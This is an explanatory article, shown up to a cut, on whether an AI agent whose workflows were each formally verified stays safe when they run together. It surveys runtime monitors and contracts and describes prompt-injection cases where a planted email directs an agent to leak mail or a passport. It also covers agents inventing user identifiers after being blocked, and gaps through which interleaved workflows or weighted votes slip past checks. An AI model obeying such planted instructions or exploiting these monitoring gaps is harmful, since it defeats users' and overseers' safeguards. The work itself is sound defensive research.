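# Does an AI agent stay safe across workflows that were each verified separately?

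## What does it mean to verify an agent one workflow at a time?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. As Hong, She and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, the model typically either calls a tool, such as a payment system or a customer database, or replies to the user at each step. The tool's output is added to the text the model uses to choose its next step. Businesses now use such agents in customer support, health care and software development, where a single leaked patient database or irreversible transfer can do severe damage. Better models break the rules less often. When Hong and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on a customer-service benchmark, the share of runs with a violation fell from 52% to 20%. But a company that must prevent even one bad transfer needs a guarantee,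 which a lower violation rate does not provide.

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a program follows a stated rule. Proving this about everything an agent might ever do is far harder than proving it about one job, so engineers divide the agent's work into workflows. A workflow is a bounded kind of task that the agent carries out in steps, such as paying suppliers, issuing refunds or summarising the morning's mail. Engineers give each workflow its own small model, rules and proof. The agent then runs all the workflows, perhaps at the same time and on the same accounts and files, and it is not obvious what the separate proofs still guarantee.

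### Models, specifications and traces

A workflow's constraint model is a small model that lists the states the task can be in, the actions that lead from one state to another, and the rules on those actions. A constraint model for refunds might contain an order, an amount and a flag for a manager's approval, but it would contain nothing about suppliers. The specification is the exact statement of what the workflow must do or must never do. Hong and colleagues' example is a rule that refunds above $50 need approval.

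Exact specifications are hard to write. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt. A natural specification is that neither file exists afterwards, but a plan that deletes every text file also meets it, and a verifier will pass that plan. The specification therefore needs a frame condition, a clause requiring that everything else stay unchanged. Frame conditions matter more once an agent has several workflows, because "everything else" then includes the files that the other workflows are using.

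A trace is the ordered record of the states and actions in one run. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as a sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A violation of a safety property always happens at a definite point in the trace, and nothing later can undo it. Formally, P is a safety property if every trace σ outside P has a finite opening stretch, its first i states, that cannot be extended to a trace in P. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, meaning that however a run has gone so far, some continuation could still satisfy the property.

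"The agent never pays an invoice twice" is a safety property. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is a liveness property. "The agent pays every approved invoice within thirty days" is a safety property again, because on day thirty-one the breach is there in the trace. An agent that does nothing at all satisfies the rule against double payment perfectly, which is worth remembering whenever somebody calls a system safe in this sense. (Much of the AI literature uses "safety" more loosely, for freedom from serious harm.)

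Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the two are proved differently. One typically proves liveness by finding a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot decrease forever. One proves safety by finding an invariant, a statement about the state that must always be true, such as "total spending is at most 100", and showing that it holds at the start and that every action preserves it. In a constraint model, "every action" means every action of the one workflow being verified.

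### Proof in advance and checks at run time

Engineers can enforce a workflow's specification before the workflow runs or while it runs. Meijer's main example shows both. A user asks for a summary of her mail, and one message contains planted instructions to send the summaries to an outsider. In Meijer's scheme, the model writes out the whole workflow (fetch the mail, summarise it, return the summary) before it calls any tools. A checker then searches the written workflow for any way fetched mail could end up in a message addressed outside the company. If it finds one, the workflow does not start.

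The alternative is a runtime check, a program that examines each action before the agent carries it out and can allow, change or block it. In the mail example, the check is a small automaton that stays in a compliant state until the agent tries to send a summary to an external address, then moves to an error state.

A proof made in advance covers every path through the workflow, but it requires the complete workflow. A runtime check can handle plans the agent makes up as it goes, but it cannot verify actions the agent has not yet generated, as Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. Meijer adds that a monitor often steps in late. For example, it may block an outgoing message only after the agent has read the private mail. Meijer recommends combining the two methods, much as Java checks a program's types before running it and its array bounds during the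 run.

Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies of agent specification, verification and enforcement. Fifteen describe checks made before execution, eight during it and six afterwards. Checks made afterwards help an auditor but don't prevent unsafe actions. Most of the fifteen need a finite workflow graph defined in advance. *Agentproof* (2026) takes such a graph and tests, for example, whether the agent can reach a destructive tool or skip a human review. In the survey's notation, a plan π is a finite sequence of actions, φ is a safety property, and π ⊨ φ means that the plan's trace satisfies φ. Dantas and colleagues rank even this, safety over a whole plan rather than a single action, among the main open problems.

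A property that someone has proved or enforced for one workflow, within that workflow's constraint model, is a local guarantee.

### Why people start with small models

The general case for guarantees of this kind comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper whose seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that testing cannot give high confidence in a powerful system, because testers can always miss the input that matters. A guaranteed safe system would instead have three parts:

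- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that a model of the world need not be complete, which is their reply to the objection that nobody can write one down. How much detail the model needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. Their proposal favors narrow tasks because, as they observe, specifications are easier to write for task-specific services than for general assistants, where one soon has to define "harm".

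Some evidence suggests that narrowness helps in practice. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security, looking for rules precise enough to check against an agent's actions. They found such rules for the agent as a whole in five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents and in none of the 55 for general-purpose agents. In three domain-specific benchmarks, they found that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the requirements, nearly always with a simple check. Three benchmarks is a small sample, and the team had to generate the rules for one of them with a language model. The simple checks also mostly test a single call, for instance whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. They are less suited to enforcing a limit on what several workflows spend in total.

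Verifying workflows one at a time also leaves far fewer states to check. Model checking, the standard automatic method, explores the states that a system can reach. Its chronic problem, as Cohen and Namjoshi (2008) describe, is that the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of components. If ten workflows have 20 states each, checking them separately means exploring 200 states, while checking them together can mean exploring 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

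Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should also cover all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. A model of payments that leaves out refunds meets this condition only if refunds cannot affect whatever the payments specification is about. They can if payments and refunds draw on the same budget. So by the standard of Dalrymple and colleagues, proving each workflow safe separately is not yet enough to make an agent guaranteed safe.

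Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, planned a "gatekeeper" that would keep an AI agent within agreed specifications for a given application, using a model of only the task-relevant parts of the world. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the programme has since changed direction because general-purpose models were improving too fast for a dedicated machine-learning effort to be worth funding. Ammann, in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (2026), reports that £18 million went to verification tools instead, and considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. That version still lists moving from verified components to system-level properties as an ambition.

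### The question, stated exactly

Each workflow i, from 1 to n, has a constraint model Mᵢ and a specification φᵢ. Mᵢ ⊨ φᵢ means that every trace of the model satisfies the specification. Φ is a global property, one that the whole agent must have across all its workflows. If Mᵢ ⊨ φᵢ for every i, does the combined agent, running all n workflows in the same real environment, satisfy Φ?

An AI agent does not, in general, stay safe across workflows that were each verified separately, and computer scientists have known about the underlying problem for decades. Clarke, Long and McMillan (1989), in *Compositional model checking*, wanted to deduce global properties of parallel processes from local ones, and the main difficulty they named was that local properties often fail to hold globally. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, show that AI agents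 which are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a deliberately small example: two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately can reach it by combining their capabilities, because one step requires two capabilities at once. Both 2026 papers are about groups of agents, but the small example would work the same way if the capabilities belonged to two workflows of one agent.

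A counterexample shows that the inference is not valid for every agent, but it would be more useful to know which agents it is valid for.

The inference from the φᵢ to Φ can fail in two ways. First, each φᵢ holds in a model where usually only workflow i changes anything. The combined agent can produce traces that no single model contains, and φᵢ may be false in some of them. Second, even if every φᵢ holds in the combined agent, together they may not imply Φ.

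It also matters whether one starts from Φ or from the φᵢ. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend compositional reasoning, which splits the top-level obligation into smaller obligations for the components. Someone who works that way chooses the φᵢ so that they imply Φ. But when an agent acquires its workflows one by one, the φᵢ already exist, perhaps written by different teams, before anyone asks about Φ.

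It also matters which of four ways the workflows are combined, and one agent may use all four. The simplest is sequence, where one workflow finishes before the next begins. The later workflow's proof then applies only if the earlier workflow ends in a state that the proof allows as a starting point. Workflows can also interleave, with steps of one running between steps of another. The number of possible orders then grows very quickly, and two workflows of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

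Workflows can also affect each other through shared state, meaning data or resources that more than one of them reads or changes, even if they never run at the same time. *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks* (2026) allows for such links in its workflow graphs. A block may change something the agent stores, such as a trust score, and so alter a later interaction rather than the current one. Finally, one workflow may pass data to another. Suppose a mail workflow keeps its summaries inside the company, as its specification requires, and a newsletter workflow sends text to outside subscribers, as its own specification allows. If the summaries become the newsletter's input, private mail leaves the company, although neither workflow alone contains a route from the mailbox to outside subscribers.

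### A payment, a refund and a cap

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent runs a payments workflow and a refunds workflow under a joint spending cap of 100, in thousands of dollars. The payments workflow must pay a bill of 60, and the refunds workflow must return 45. Each workflow records its own spending, payments in sA and refunds in sB, both starting at zero. Before spending, each workflow reads both records, adds the amount it is about to spend, and goes ahead only if the total is at most 100. The global property Φ is that sA + sB ≤ 100 at every moment, and each workflow's own specification is also Φ.

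In the constraint model for payments, only the payments workflow changes the state, so sB keeps the value that the check read. The check establishes that sA + 60 + sB ≤ 100. Spending then raises sA by 60, so the new total is the one that passed the check, and the invariant holds. The proof for refunds is the same with 45 in place of 60. If the agent runs the two workflows in sequence, in either order, the total in the second check is 105 and that workflow stops.

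Now let the agent interleave them.

| Step | Action | sA | sB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payments checks: 0 + 60 + 0 ≤ 100, passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Refunds checks: 0 + 45 + 0 ≤ 100, passes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Payments spends 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | Refunds spends 45 | 60 | 45 | 105 |

The figures come from *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026), which uses them to argue for putting a single arbiter in charge of all changes to the state. In Sterling's version, two agents each see only their own part of the state. Here each workflow can see the other's spending and checks it, but the total still reaches 105. The two checks and two spends can occur in six orders, and in four of them both checks pass before either workflow spends, so this result doesn't require an unlucky order of events.

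## What do today's verifiers of AI agents prove, and how far does the proof reach?

In the payment example, each workflow had a correct proof about a model in which nothing else spent money. Existing verifiers of AI agents also prove properties of models. Whether a verifier would stop the overspend depends on what it checks, when it checks, what state it can access, and what it assumes about the rest. The last two matter most because they determine how far a guarantee extends beyond a single workflow.

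### From a policy sentence to a blocked call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Agent-C, a runtime check that acts while the language model is still producing a tool call. The paper's first example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer-service conversations under a written policy. The retail policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else.

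Someone first has to turn that sentence into a formal rule. For the tool that shows the details of an order o, the rule in logical notation is roughly:

∀t: call(t) = get_order_details(o) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: call(t′) = find_user_id_by_email ∧ out(t′) ≠ error ∧ out(t′) = ownerₜ(o) ∧ existsₜ(o)

In words, the agent may open an order only if it has already looked up a customer by email, the lookup succeeded, and the customer it returned owns the order. The subscript t means that Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database when the call is made. This rule covers only one tool and one of the two ways to identify a customer, so the rest of the policy sentence needs further rules.

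Now a customer asks to return a camera and gives an order number, and the model begins a call to get_order_details. Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. It parses the model's output into a tool name and arguments.
2. It reads the facts that the rule mentions, using read-only functions that the tool's developers supply.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace, translates the trace into logic, and asks Z3, an automatic solver, whether any finite continuation of this trace satisfies the rules.
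4. The solver finds none, because there was no earlier lookup and no later action can create one. Agent-C discards the call and the model generates another.

The same call passes once the model has looked up the customer. When Kamath and colleagues ran this case with DynaGuard, a guardrail that uses a second language model as a judge, the agent disclosed the order to someone it had not identified.

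Step 3 checks that some compliant continuation exists because a rule may require a later action. Even a compliant run leaves the rule "After opening a file, close it" unfulfilled until it closes the file. Agent-C therefore checks again when the model tries to finish, and flags the session as an error if an obligation is still unmet.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace so far complies with the rules and Agent-C allows a call, the trace with that call added also complies. By induction, every session that starts with an empty trace and ends normally obeys the rules. The theorem covers only the formal rules, which may not capture the full meaning of the written policy. For example, the retail policy allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, while the formal version accepts any payment method whose identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and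 colleagues call this translation faithful, but it doesn't establish that the card exists or that the customer owns it, so another rule or the refund tool itself has to check both.

Language models can write such rules, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into rules that gave the same scores as the hand-written ones. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark for a different task, writing problems in a formal planning language, on which 96.1% of GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid but only 24.8% had the intended meaning. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer models probably do much better. But a solver can't detect that a valid rule has the wrong meaning, because it processes only the formal rule.

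Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, running each experiment three times. "Completed" in the table means that the agent finished the task and obeyed the policy.

| Agent | Retail: obeyed policy | Retail: completed | Airline: obeyed policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
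| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

The evaluation also included 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a user tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29% of the retail tasks on its own and in none with Agent-C. The theorem predicts the columns of 100% if the agent is scored by the rules that Agent-C enforces. The completion columns are more informative, because a guard can achieve perfect compliance by blocking everything. Agent-C also increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

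These completion rates bear on a finding that Dantas and colleagues consider the most consequential in their survey. In another τ-bench study, a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. After a block, the agents invented user identifiers and tried again. Dantas and colleagues write that Kamath and colleagues do not report safe completion, but the completion score above measures essentially that. So enforcement does not always lead to such low rates of safe completion. The other study used two smaller models and a different guard, and either could explain the difference.

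Suppose Agent-C enforces the joint cap of 100 with a rule that reads the total spent so far and requires that total plus the new amount to be at most 100. Within one session, calls happen one at a time, so after a payment of 60 Agent-C blocks the refund of 45. If payments and refunds run in two separate sessions, the interleaving that reached 105 is possible again. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process modifies the tools' state, and here another process does.

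### Checking the workflow before it runs

*Agentproof* automatically extracts workflow graphs from four popular agent frameworks. Each node is a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a human review. A simple graph search can then find some defects. In one email workflow, the step that drafts replies to ordinary mail had no connection to the step that sends them, so those replies would never have been sent.

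For a rule about the order of events, the checker builds a small automaton with a violation state, much like the one in the earlier mail example. It then explores the pairs (v, q), where v is a node of the graph and q is a state of the automaton. If no reachable pair contains a violation state, no path through the graph breaks the rule. With |V| nodes and |Q| automaton states, there are at most |V|·|Q| pairs, so the search is fast.

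The researchers tested the checker on 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, which they wrote themselves and seeded with typical defects. The checker found structural defects in five workflows and no human review step in ten, though some of those arguably didn't need one. It also found an ordering-rule violation that ten random runs of the same workflow had missed. On synthetic graphs of 5,000 nodes, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds. According to the paper, the defect rates show what the checker can detect but don't measure how common such defects are in real systems.

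A path in this analysis follows edges from one node to the next. If a workflow splits into two branches that run at the same time, each path follows only one of them. The analysis therefore doesn't cover runs in which the branches' steps interleave, even within a single workflow.

The automata's input also includes tool names but not amounts. Payments of 6 and 60 are the same event to them, so the payments and refunds workflows would both pass whatever the cap was. One of the 15 rules in the evaluation also doesn't match its label, which is deployment approval. It requires an approval after a deployment, and its automaton reports a violation only if a second deployment comes before the approval.

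The guarantee also holds only if the extracted graph is the one the framework will execute. For one of the four frameworks, the checker recognises human review steps by the word "human" in their names. If the graph changes during a run, the guarantee no longer holds until someone checks the new graph.

In VeriGuard, a Google system, a language model writes a policy as program code, a prover verifies that code before deployment, and the verified code then filters the agent's actions at runtime. Dantas and colleagues note that the policy must be finite and fixed in advance.

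### Contracts over a session

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a runtime system that divides each rule into an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes the agent's environment, for instance that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The guarantee states what the agent must do in that environment. In one example, the guarantee requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. When a contract fails, the system reports whether the agent or its environment was at fault.

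Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Condition | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

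With a weaker model, the prompt's score on forbidden tasks fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. A deterministic check has this advantage because its result on a given trace doesn't depend on which model produced the trace.

The other three evaluations used recorded runs. Xiao and colleagues replayed runs of 22 models from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that use planted instructions. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, ContrAgent flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe.

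The third test, on τ²-bench, shows how many rule violations a task-completion score can miss. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks across the three domains, but on none of those tasks did all four attempts follow the rules. Most of the violations were of one minor rule against sending the user text and making a tool call in the same turn. Without that rule, all four attempts were successful and compliant on 59%, 26% and 19% of tasks in the three domains.

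In a further replay of SOPBench, the contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, compared with 98% in the live test. Xiao and colleagues then supplied the correct value of the most influential fact, whether the forbidden action had succeeded, but the figure rose only to 75.4%. They conclude that the contracts did not cover the remaining violations.

ContrAgent keeps a separate history and separate counters for each session. If two sessions each count their own spending from zero against a cap of 100, they can spend 200 between them. ContrAgent can also miss untrusted data that moves between workflows. It recognises such data by matching values in a tool call to values in an earlier tool output, and it doesn't track information that the model has rewritten, such as the mail summaries that end up in a newsletter in the earlier example.

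Before a run, ContrAgent checks whether at least one trace could satisfy all its contracts together. Formally, it tests whether the conjunction of Aᵢ ∧ Gᵢ over all contracts is satisfiable, where Aᵢ is the assumption of contract i and Gᵢ is its guarantee. This finds contradictory rules, such as one that requires a call and another that forbids it. It can't show that the contracts together imply a global property Φ, because compatible rules can still allow a harmful trace.

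The actions of other agents count as part of the environment, and Xiao and colleagues leave composing contracts across agents to future work. They describe one system that works across agents, FORGE by Palumbo and colleagues, which builds policies written in the logic language Datalog into deployments with several agents. A FORGE policy can require that something has already happened, but it can't require a follow-up action.

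### A proof with every call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) offers the strongest guarantee. It proves that a contract's constraints hold at every moment, for every sequence of requests and for every agent, including a malicious one. The agent must attach a mathematical proof to each tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then runs the tool. Finding a proof may be hard, but the agent does that work, and the Airlock can easily check the result without trusting the agent.

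Let C be the constraint, and let D(i, s, s′) mean that a tool with input i, starting in state s, may pass through or end in state s′. The agent sees only part of the state, its view. For every active state s that satisfies C and is compatible with that view, the agent must prove:

(∃s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′))

The second half, the usual step in proving an invariant, requires that if C holds before the call, it holds throughout. The first half rules out calls for which the model D describes no outcome. Without it, the second half would automatically be true of such a call, and the Airlock would have to let it through. Because the world can change while the agent prepares its proof, the full version also requires the proof to cover a set number of the Airlock's own control steps between the view and the call.

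In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract with a €2,000 budget. The agent may send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. It receives a planted email with instructions to send the passport elsewhere, and it tries to do so. The Airlock doesn't detect the attack, but it doesn't need to, because the statement the agent would have to prove is false and therefore has no valid proof.

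The guarantee covers every agent, but not every environment. It holds only if D includes everything that can happen during a call, including changes the tool doesn't cause, such as a hotel cancelling a booking. In the payment example, for instance, if one contract covers both payments and refunds, the Airlock runs the calls one after another. After the payment of 60, the agent can't prove that adding 45 keeps the total within 100, so the refund doesn't go through.

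Suppose instead that payments and refunds have separate contracts but share the budget. An accurate model of the payment tool must then allow for a refund of 45 during the payment. The total might then reach 105, so the agent can't prove the payment safe, and the Airlock blocks a payment that might have been harmless. If the model's author forgot about refunds, the proof succeeds and the actual total can reach 105, even though the proof checker works correctly in both cases.

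Ciliberto and colleagues support their claims with theorems rather than benchmark scores, and they formalised the theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4. They also introduce reusable modules that package tools with models and guarantees, so that one payment module can serve many contracts. Their construction covers one agent under one contract.

### Calls, sessions, workflows and agents

| System | What it checks | When | State it can see | What it assumes | Reach |
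|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentproof* | Paths through a workflow graph | Before deployment | Step types and tool names | The extracted graph is the one that runs | One workflow |
| Agent-C | Each call against the trace so far | As the model generates the call | The session's trace, and tool state through read-only functions | No other process changes tool state | One session |
| ContrAgent | Each event against every contract | Before calls and when results arrive, or on a recording | The session's history, context and counters | The framework reports events faithfully | One session |
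| Proof-Carrying Contracts | A proof attached to each call | Before the call | The agent's view of the state | Tool models cover what really happens, outside changes included | One agent under one contract |

The three runtime systems check one call at a time, but their guarantees extend beyond a single call because each check builds on earlier ones. How far they extend depends on where the record begins and ends. If a session contains several workflows, the guarantee covers all of them, provided that someone has written rules for the combination. If a workflow spans two sessions, a session guarantee covers neither the whole workflow nor the whole agent.

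None of these systems was tested on separately verified workflows that shared state. *Agentproof* checked its 18 workflows one by one. The closest case is probably the retail half of τ-bench, where Kamath and colleagues had an agent handle returns and other order changes in one database. But one set of rules governed all of that work and one trace recorded it, so the test didn't require combining separate proofs.

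### Composing rules and composing workflows

Dantas and colleagues report progress on what they call compositional specification. They say that *Agentproof* and another system, AgentVerify, write and verify properties separately for each concern, such as the agent's memory, its tool calls and human approval, and then combine them. A team can change the rules on memory without verifying everything again, and a specialist can audit one concern alone. Their survey recommends the approach to companies that deploy agents.

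Combining proofs of several properties is easier than composing workflows, because all the properties concern the same system. If M ⊨ φ₁ and M ⊨ φ₂, then M ⊨ φ₁ ∧ φ₂, since every trace of M satisfies both. With two workflows, each proof concerns its own model, M₁ or M₂, and neither covers the extra traces of the combined agent. A company could therefore follow the survey's advice fully within each workflow and still have no guarantee about the two together.

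Dantas and colleagues found no general method for composing guarantees across several agents. Only two of the 38 studies verify multi-agent systems, one of which checks how a language model assigns tasks to robots in manufacturing. Both combine the whole system into a single automaton, which is sound but brings back the exponential growth in states. Verifying several agents running concurrently is PSPACE-complete in the size of the components, and all known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The same result applies to one agent's concurrent workflows, since it doesn't depend on whether the components belong to one agent or several.

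A method's absence from the survey's 38 studies is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. A single reviewer selected the studies, and when three reviewers later screened a repeated search, they agreed on 11 eligible papers that the survey had missed. Dantas and colleagues also rate the evidence for perfect runtime compliance in closed domains as "very low" in certainty, because it comes from two studies in narrow settings. They suggest formal contracts that specify what each segment of a plan needs and delivers, but they list composing segments that an agent invents during the run as an open problem.

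## If every constraint is enforced all the time, do they all hold together?

Yes, they do if every constraint is a safety property of the agent's whole trace, and each check examines every action of every workflow and only allows or blocks it. Any number of such checks can then run together, and the resulting trace satisfies all the constraints.

Alpern and Schneider note that safety properties are closed under intersection, meaning that if P₁ and P₂ are safety properties, so is the set of traces that belong to both. Any trace outside that set must lie outside P₁ or P₂, say P₁. Because P₁ is a safety property, some opening stretch of the trace has no continuation in P₁, so it has no continuation in the intersection either. Liveness properties are not closed under intersection. For example, "from some point on, the account stays open" and "from some point on, the account stays closed" are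 both liveness properties, but no trace satisfies both.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) concludes that when several monitors each watch a program's steps and stop it just before a violation, running them together enforces all of their policies. One monitor can't make another fail, because ruling out more runs never makes a program violate a safety property. A company can therefore split a complicated policy into simple rules and write a separate check for each.

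If the agent enforces every φᵢ on its whole trace, every φᵢ holds in the combined agent. This removes one of the two ways the inference from the φᵢ to Φ can fail. The other remains, because the φᵢ together may still not imply Φ. Also, some harms are not properties of single traces.

### Two automata side by side

One of Schneider's examples is a rule that forbids sending a message after reading a file. A two-state automaton enforces it. The automaton starts in "nothing read", moves permanently to "file read" when the agent reads a file, and from then on blocks every message. Now add a second rule, that the agent may not send anything until a manager approves. Its automaton moves from "not approved" to "approved". To combine the rules, pair the states:

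| State of the file rule | State of the approval rule | May the agent send? | Blocked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing read | Not approved | No | Approval rule |
| Nothing read | Approved | Yes | |
| File read | Not approved | No | Both rules |
| File read | Approved | No | File rule |

The agent can send only in the one state where both rules permit it. In practice, nobody has to build this table. Although k two-state automata may have 2ᵏ combined states, a system that runs them side by side stores only their k current states. Adding a rule at run time therefore takes little computation, even though verifying the whole combination in advance may take a lot.

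In supervisory control theory, controllers called supervisors steer a system by disabling some of its events. *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (Ramadge and Wonham, 1989) gives the example of a factory where three machines share a buffer, and four rules govern the buffer and the order of repairs. A single supervisor for all four rules needed 96 states and 302 transitions. Four small supervisors running in parallel controlled the factory in exactly the same way.

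The automata do have to keep the same record of events. Suppose a third check blocks an approval because the person who gave it isn't a manager. If the approval automaton has already moved to "approved", it will let through a message that nobody with authority approved. So the system should collect every check's verdict, then update the automata only if the action goes ahead. *Composing Security Policies with Polymer* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2005) presents a policy language for Java programs with a similar separation. One kind of method returns a suggestion about an action, and another updates the policy's state as the system follows the suggestions.

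### When a block isn't final

The result also depends on how the system combines the checks' verdicts. Access-control systems have long had a standard rule, called deny-overrides, under which a single denial blocks the action. Some designers might instead give each check a score and a weight and add up the weighted scores. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) shows exactly when such a total can allow an action that one of the checks denied.

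Let check i give a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning a block, and let the system admit an action if w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ is at least a threshold τ. If check j blocks, the total can't exceed the sum of the other weights. This ceiling is highest when the blocking check is the one with the smallest weight. So a blocked action can get through if and only if

τ ≤ W − min wᵢ,

where W is the sum of all the weights. With three checks of weight 1 and a threshold of 2, a refund can go out over the spending cap because the identity and approval checks passed. At a threshold of 2.5, every block holds. Besanson tried 264 combinations of weights and thresholds on three checks. The worst of them admitted 48 of the 98 sets of verdicts in which at least one check had held the action back. Besanson has no objection to weighted scores for choosing among actions that every check allows.

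### When the rules count differently

Budgets raise a further problem, because two rules can use the same word for different quantities. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) defines contracts for agents that probe websites for security holes. In the running example, the agent may send only two types of web request, only to a client's own subdomains, and no more than 10,000 in total. A monitor adds up budget use over the entire trace. A proof checked in Lean shows that the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract whatever the agent proposes, as long as every relevant effect passes through the monitor.

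David and colleagues combine two contracts by keeping the targets and actions that both allow, keeping every prohibition from either, and taking the smaller of each pair of budgets. They prove that a trace satisfying the combined contract satisfies both originals, but only if the originals track the same resources, assign the same costs and recognise the same data flows. These conditions are easy to violate. Suppose the payments contract counts invoices against the budget and treats refunds as free, while the refunds contract does the reverse. The combined contract uses the first contract's accounting, so it never counts refunds against the budget, and the cap in the refunds contract has no effect.

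### Rules that apply only inside their own workflow

The joint cap of 100 shows what happens when a rule covers only some of the agent's actions. The agent pays 60 and then tries to refund 45.

| Rule | Payment of 60 | Refund of 45 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total at most 100, checked whenever either workflow spends | Allowed | Blocked | 60 |
| Total at most 100, checked only when payments spends | Allowed | Not checked | 105 |
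| Each workflow's own spending at most 100 | Allowed | Allowed | 105 |

Only the rule in the first row guarantees Φ. The guarantee holds however the workflows interleave, provided that the check and the spending happen in one step, which they don't in the original example. Under the rule in the second row, the result depends on which workflow goes first. If the refund does, the payment check counts the 45 already spent and blocks the 60. Under the last rule, as with ContrAgent's separate session counters, both caps hold but the total can reach 200.

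This is consistent with the closure result, because the agent enforces the intersection of its rules in each case. In the last two rows, however, that intersection is weaker than Φ. Separate caps of 55 and 45 would imply Φ, but they would also block the payment of 60 on a day with no refunds.

Cleverer local checks cannot avoid this trade-off, according to a result that Ramadge and Wonham report. They consider several supervisors, each of which can observe and disable only some events. Suppose the supervisors must allow exactly a chosen set of traces. Then, whenever an event would break the rules, at least one supervisor that can disable it must have observed enough to distinguish the history so far from every history after which the event is permitted.

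A refunds supervisor that doesn't observe payments can't meet this condition, because it can't distinguish a day on which the agent has paid out 60 from a day on which nothing has happened. A refund of 45 would exceed the cap on the first day but not on the second, and the payments supervisor can't disable refunds. So any pair of purely local checks either lets the total reach 105, which is over the cap, or blocks spending that would have stayed under it.

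### Rules that leave the agent stuck

Even when every check works correctly, two sensible rules can leave the agent with no permitted way to finish its work.

Suppose the agent owes a customer the refund of 45 today, so a rule forbids closing the day's books until the refund has gone out. The cap of 100 also applies. The agent can pay the bill of 60, issue the refund and close the books, each at most once. The days that each rule accepts as complete are:

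- under the cap: close; pay, close; refund, close;
- under the refund rule: refund, close; pay, refund, close; refund, pay, close.

Suppose the agent pays the bill first. If only the cap applied, it could then close the books, and if only the refund rule applied, it could issue the refund and then close them. With both rules in force it can do neither, because the refund would bring the total to 105, which is over the cap, and the refund rule requires the refund before the books can close.

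Ramadge and Wonham give the exact condition for avoiding this. Let K₁ and K₂ be the sets of completed traces that two supervisors allow, and let pre(K) be the set of all opening stretches of traces in K. The two sets are nonconflicting if

pre(K₁ ∩ K₂) = pre(K₁) ∩ pre(K₂).

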